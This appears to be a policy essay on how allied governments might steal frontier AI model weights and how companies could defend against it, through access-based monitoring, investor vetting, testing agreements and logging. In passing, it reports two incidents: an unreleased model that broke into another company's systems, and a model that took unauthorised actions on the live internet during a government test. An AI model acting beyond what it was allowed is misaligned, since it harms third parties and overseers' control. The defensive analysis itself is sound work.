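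OpenAI describes its security mostly by listing its controls. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person, and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. These controls would work against allied states as well as hostile ones, but an outsider cannot judge from the list how capable an attacker they would stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 safety rules, asked OpenAI to state which actors it planned to withstand and which it did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the rules again in August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems.

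Public debate focuses much more clearly on hostile states. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a commentary from May 2025, is about securing weights against "foreign adversaries", and its main example is China. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, told the magazine that a national AI project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with an AI project of its own. That is reasonable advice about the most expensive defences, but it does not address a friendly state that already has people in the building and so needs no elaborate operation.

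### Why an ally might want a model

In 2026 AI companies began to restrict who could use some of their strongest models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the position in early June. Anthropic claimed that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other unnamed organisations. The American government also had access, as did the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. After talks with the EU, Anthropic had offered it access too. OpenAI let the European Commission use its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and offered the model to cybersecurity defenders whose identity it had checked.

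Most other governments and central banks had access to neither model. The companies were not targeting any country, and they had a decent reason to limit access, since a tool that finds flaws for repair can also help attackers find them. But a government without access could not use the models to check its own networks, and it knew that other governments could.

The next models were even more capable. In August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI meant this as a warning, but an intelligence agency could just as easily take it as a sign that the model was worth stealing.

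Forethought, a research group, expects that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and suggests that the United States might then produce 99 percent of the world's output. It worries that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would be left with little economic or military power. This scenario is extreme, but a government that gave it even a small chance would have a stronger motive to obtain the weights than most states in the older cases had to spy.

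Chatham House sees two options for these countries. They can align with the United States or China and offer data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, or they can work with other middle powers to share information about threats and negotiate as a bloc. It prefers the second, because a country that has picked a side may still lack the best models in a crisis. Neither Chatham House nor Forethought advises these countries to steal anything.

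Forethought recommends that middle powers bargain harder. It proposes that they build data centres for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, and invest heavily in the companies once they go public. It also says middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington shuts them out. It suggests they might later demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its side of the deal. Forethought does not recommend that they develop their own frontier models, because catching up would be very hard.

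A state following this advice has a good reason not to steal, because a theft would ruin the negotiations. The danger comes if the bargain fails, when the ally might already have data centres on its soil, a large shareholding and close contacts with the company's staff, all acquired honestly. Israel also bargained first, signing contracts with France for the reactor and the fighters, and it turned to Sulzer and Antwerp after French supplies became unreliable.

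Some allies might not need to steal. A reader commenting on Forethought's article pointed out that Google DeepMind is still registered in Britain, and that the British government could take it over as a "nuclear option".

The concern that allied states might steal from AI companies is inferred from earlier cases involving engines, uranium and centrifuges, and there is little evidence from AI itself. RAND counts at least one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both apparently began with people who had permission to use the model. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak looks like the work of a government, but both are at least consistent with the older cases, in which trusted people did most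 of the damage.

### Would a theft be worth it?

An ally can usually buy access to a good model. The company then supplies the computers and keeps replacing the model with better ones, while a stolen copy starts to go out of date immediately. Similarly, the Atar drawings lost much of their value to Israel once it could license a better American engine.

An AI company can see what a customer asks, refuse some requests, and end the service. RAND points out that someone who has the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. That difference might matter a great deal to a defence ministry, since few intelligence agencies would want an American company to have a record of their questions. A customer may also pay and not receive the goods, as happened to Israel when France kept 50 Mirages in a warehouse. Buying access is therefore a good substitute for stealing the weights if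 a government wants the model for hospitals or tax offices, but not if it wants the model for secret work.

The risk of exposure should also deter allies, though the penalty may be light. Switzerland and the United States both stayed on good terms with Israel after the Mirage and krytron cases.

An AI company could respond more harshly than those governments did by cutting off an ally that steals from it. A country that runs its banks and public services on American models would then lose far more than it gained. The threat of exposure should therefore work well on allies that already have good access, but much less well on those that companies have shut out, which also have the strongest motive to steal.

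An attacker may also expect not to get caught. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

A middle-sized country lacks the computers to use stolen weights on a large scale, but it could still use them on a smaller scale, because running a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND cites an estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. (RAND converts this to roughly $0.0065 a word, but must mean a thousand words.) At that price, $1 million buys 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words, enough to keep about 125 copies of the model generating text continuously for a year at 50 tokens a second each.

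Those are 2024 prices, and the best models now probably use more computing power on a hard task. Even so, a medium-sized intelligence agency could afford to run a stolen model to look for flaws in software or sort through intercepted messages, though it could not supply a whole economy. A country that already hosts a large data centre may not be short of computers in an emergency.

The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. RAND thinks an attacker might work this out from the weights. It also says the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the company.

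The objection that China is a larger threat than any ally is mostly correct. American counterintelligence officials have long rated China and Russia above any ally as thieves of technology, and Israel's higher rating in 2026 concerned spying on officials more than on industry. The harm from a theft also depends on who gets the model's weights. Most Americans would rather Britain had a frontier model than China, and a company with a limited security budget should put defending against China first.

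An ally that stole a model's weights might sell them, trade them or fail to protect them. The weights could then spread further, as Khan's centrifuge technology spread beyond Pakistan. RAND warns about extra copies of weights that a company's security team does not know about. A copy held by a foreign ministry is an extreme example, because the company can neither guard nor delete it.

### Access that an adversary does not have

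The best objection is that a company that can keep out China can keep out anyone weaker. RAND designed its scale this way, giving each category of attacker all the abilities of the categories below it. The argument is probably right for hacking over the internet, since defenses such as firewalls work the same way whichever country is attacking.

RAND's single ranking of attackers is less convincing for attacks that involve people and buildings. For simplicity, the ranking combines money, expertise and existing access to an organisation, though RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in each. A state with moderate skills and a well-placed contact may do better than a more powerful state without one. RAND also stresses that spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, and gives recruiting people as an example. Its list of human methods includes gaining leverage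 over a company through investments or grants, and getting permission from the company's leaders.

The most familiar way for an allied state to obtain a company's secrets is through its staff. A company worried about China may screen applicants with Chinese connections closely but barely check those who used to work for a friendly government. Khan had no clearance for the Dutch enrichment plant, but his employers sent him there anyway because they needed his help.

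An allied state could also gain access through a company's partners and investors. According to RAND, an investor could encourage a company to work with another institution, which would then get legitimate access to its systems, and the company might never realise it had been compromised. An allied state's fund might be welcome as a large investor in an American AI company, while a Chinese state fund would attract attention immediately. Forethought recommends such allied investment for reasons unrelated to espionage.

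Official testing gives some allies access that even paying customers do not have. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the safeguards were turned off deliberately for the evaluation. On 4 August the institute reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the test. A few days earlier Anthropic had reported three other incidents, which it traced to an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment.

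None of this was espionage, and testing a model without its safeguards is often the only way to learn what it can do. The tester does not need a copy of the weights, because the company can run the model on its own servers. But the tester learns what the unrestricted model can do, and may also learn of flaws in software that other countries use. Any government with a testing institute also has an intelligence service that would want this information. Security mistakes by the tester can also harm the company.

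Data centres on an ally's soil pose the hardest problem, because the ally is the government there. RAND mostly assumes in its analysis that a foreign state is trying to steal model weights in secret, but warns that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power in domestic operations. In RAND's most dramatic example, soldiers in Myanmar broke into data centres across the country during the 2021 coup and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

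A democratic ally is very unlikely to do that. It could use less drastic means, such as getting a warrant or quietly approaching a guard or technician who is one of its own citizens. The arrangement resembles the licensed production of the Mirage engine, which gave the drawings to people France could not watch.

### Screening by access instead of nationality

Becoming suspicious of employees with ties to any foreign country, friendly or not, would be an unfair and ineffective way for a company to respond to espionage among allies.

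AI Frontiers reports that by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. A company that avoided them would lose much of the field's talent. If it also avoided people with links to Britain, France, India, Israel or South Korea, it would have trouble hiring at all. Government background checks can take months or years, and the best candidates have other offers.

Suspicion by origin would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 600 of a company's 3,000 employees have family in, or sympathy for, a friendly country, and one of them is spying for it. If the company suspected all 600, it would be wrong about 599 of them. They would learn that their employer does not trust them, which might make some less willing to report a strange approach from a foreign contact. In 1996, the Pentagon blamed "strong ethnic ties" for Israeli spying, and the resulting scandal drew attention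 away from the useful part of its warning.

The method would also miss many real spies. Frauenknecht was not Jewish or Israeli, and his sympathy for Israel was ordinary in Switzerland at the time. RAND adds that a recruiter can lie about who is asking. A Chinese agent could pose as a French official to an employee who loves France, or as a campaigner for open research to one who thinks the company is too secretive, and screening that employee for ties to China would not reveal the risk.

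It is much better to monitor employees based on what they can access than on their nationality. If only 30 of a company's 3,000 employees can copy the model weights, the company can watch all 30 closely without guessing at their loyalties or disrupting the work of the other 2,970.

Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that a model's weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access to them is in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Companies can partly address this by letting researchers use a model through software that prevents them from copying it. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies would not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

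Anne Neuberger told AI Frontiers that the US National Security Agency, where she was then chief risk officer, came to treat every individual as a possible risk after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013. The agency required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and looked for unusual behaviour among all its staff. Anthropic published similar security plans in 2024. An employee who needed the model weights would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a hardware key, and the access would be temporary.

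Rules that require a colleague's approval to remove material are tiresome, but they apply to everyone equally. They would also have caught thefts like Frauenknecht's, since he could not have asked a colleague to approve the removal of 20 crates.

### Partners, testers and data centres

The simplest rule for an AI company is to let partners use its models without giving them the weights, since a government or company that wants to use a model rarely needs a copy of it. If a partner insists on running a model itself, the AI company should assume that the partner's government could get the weights if it really wanted them, and decide which models to send on that basis.

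RAND recommends that companies check their investors once they aim for Security Level 4 (SL4). These checks should include investors from friendly countries and cover what comes with an investment, such as a board seat, a joint project or a right to inspect the company's work. Anthropic already has an official who reviews major contracts for consistency with its safety policy and who could ask the same questions. Companies would also need to follow up after the initial check. In the 1990s, the American board members responsible for protecting security at foreign-owned defence contractors were mostly passive.

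Testing agreements should state who may see the results, how long the tester keeps them, and whether it may share them with other parts of its government. Sharing is the difficult term, because a government would not want to promise that its spies will never learn about a dangerous flaw in its hospitals' computers. A realistic agreement might let the tester report flaws so that someone can fix them, and require it to tell the software's maker at the same time.

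Companies with data centres abroad could limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, a complete copy takes 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this. Some considered it extremely useful, but others thought it would seriously harm legitimate users and do little to stop thieves.

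Limiting the speed of data transfers does not stop someone from stealing the hard drives. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive if the keys are kept elsewhere, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing, a newer technique, is meant to protect them while the model is running. RAND's experts widely agreed that it was a strategic next step in protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Until a company trusts it, the safest course is to keep the most sensitive models out of countries whose governments it could not refuse, and to run older models there. This would disappoint allies that had built data centres in exchange for the newest models, so both sides should agree on which models will run there before construction begins.

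### Records, and what to do when the suspect is a friend

Good records matter even more when the suspect is an ally. If a company finds traces of a Chinese intrusion, its government will probably believe it, but if the traces point to an ally's intelligence service, many people will hope for an innocent explanation, and they will find one if the records are poor. Missing production records are one reason nobody can say what happened to the Apollo uranium.

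RAND expects companies to log all sensitive activity from SL2 upwards, which is not very demanding. At SL4 it expects hardware to protect the logs, so that an intruder or a dishonest employee cannot secretly edit them. A company with a data centre abroad should also keep a copy of the logs in another country. It should log what its partners and testers do as carefully as what its own staff do, and tell them so in advance. This does little harm to honest partners, who can use the logs to clear their names if they are suspected.

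An AI company that discovers a theft by an allied state may not report it. Governments in the older cases often kept quiet when a loss embarrassed them, and a company has additional reasons to do so. It may be negotiating with the ally over a data centre or depend on it for customers. Its own government may also ask it to say nothing for the sake of the alliance.

OpenAI's framework includes a plan for deciding whether it must report an incident, written to satisfy both Californian law and the EU's code of practice. If OpenAI suspected the intelligence service of an EU member state, its obligations might require it to inform European officials, who could have trouble keeping the news from that service. This risk doesn't justify avoiding a report, but it is a reason to find out beforehand who will receive one and whether the company may leave out the suspect's name at first.

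A company could settle most of this in a page of rules. The rules would name the home-country officials to notify of any suspected theft of weights and set the same deadline, in days, for every country. They would keep the decision away from anyone who manages the relationship with the suspected partner. They should also let employees report concerns to someone else if their boss is reluctant to act. When Frits Veerman reported the centrifuge drawings he had seen at Khan's home, his employer had its own lapses to hide. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy to more than one person, including at least one executive who does not answer to the official in charge of that policy. A similar rule might have helped Veerman.
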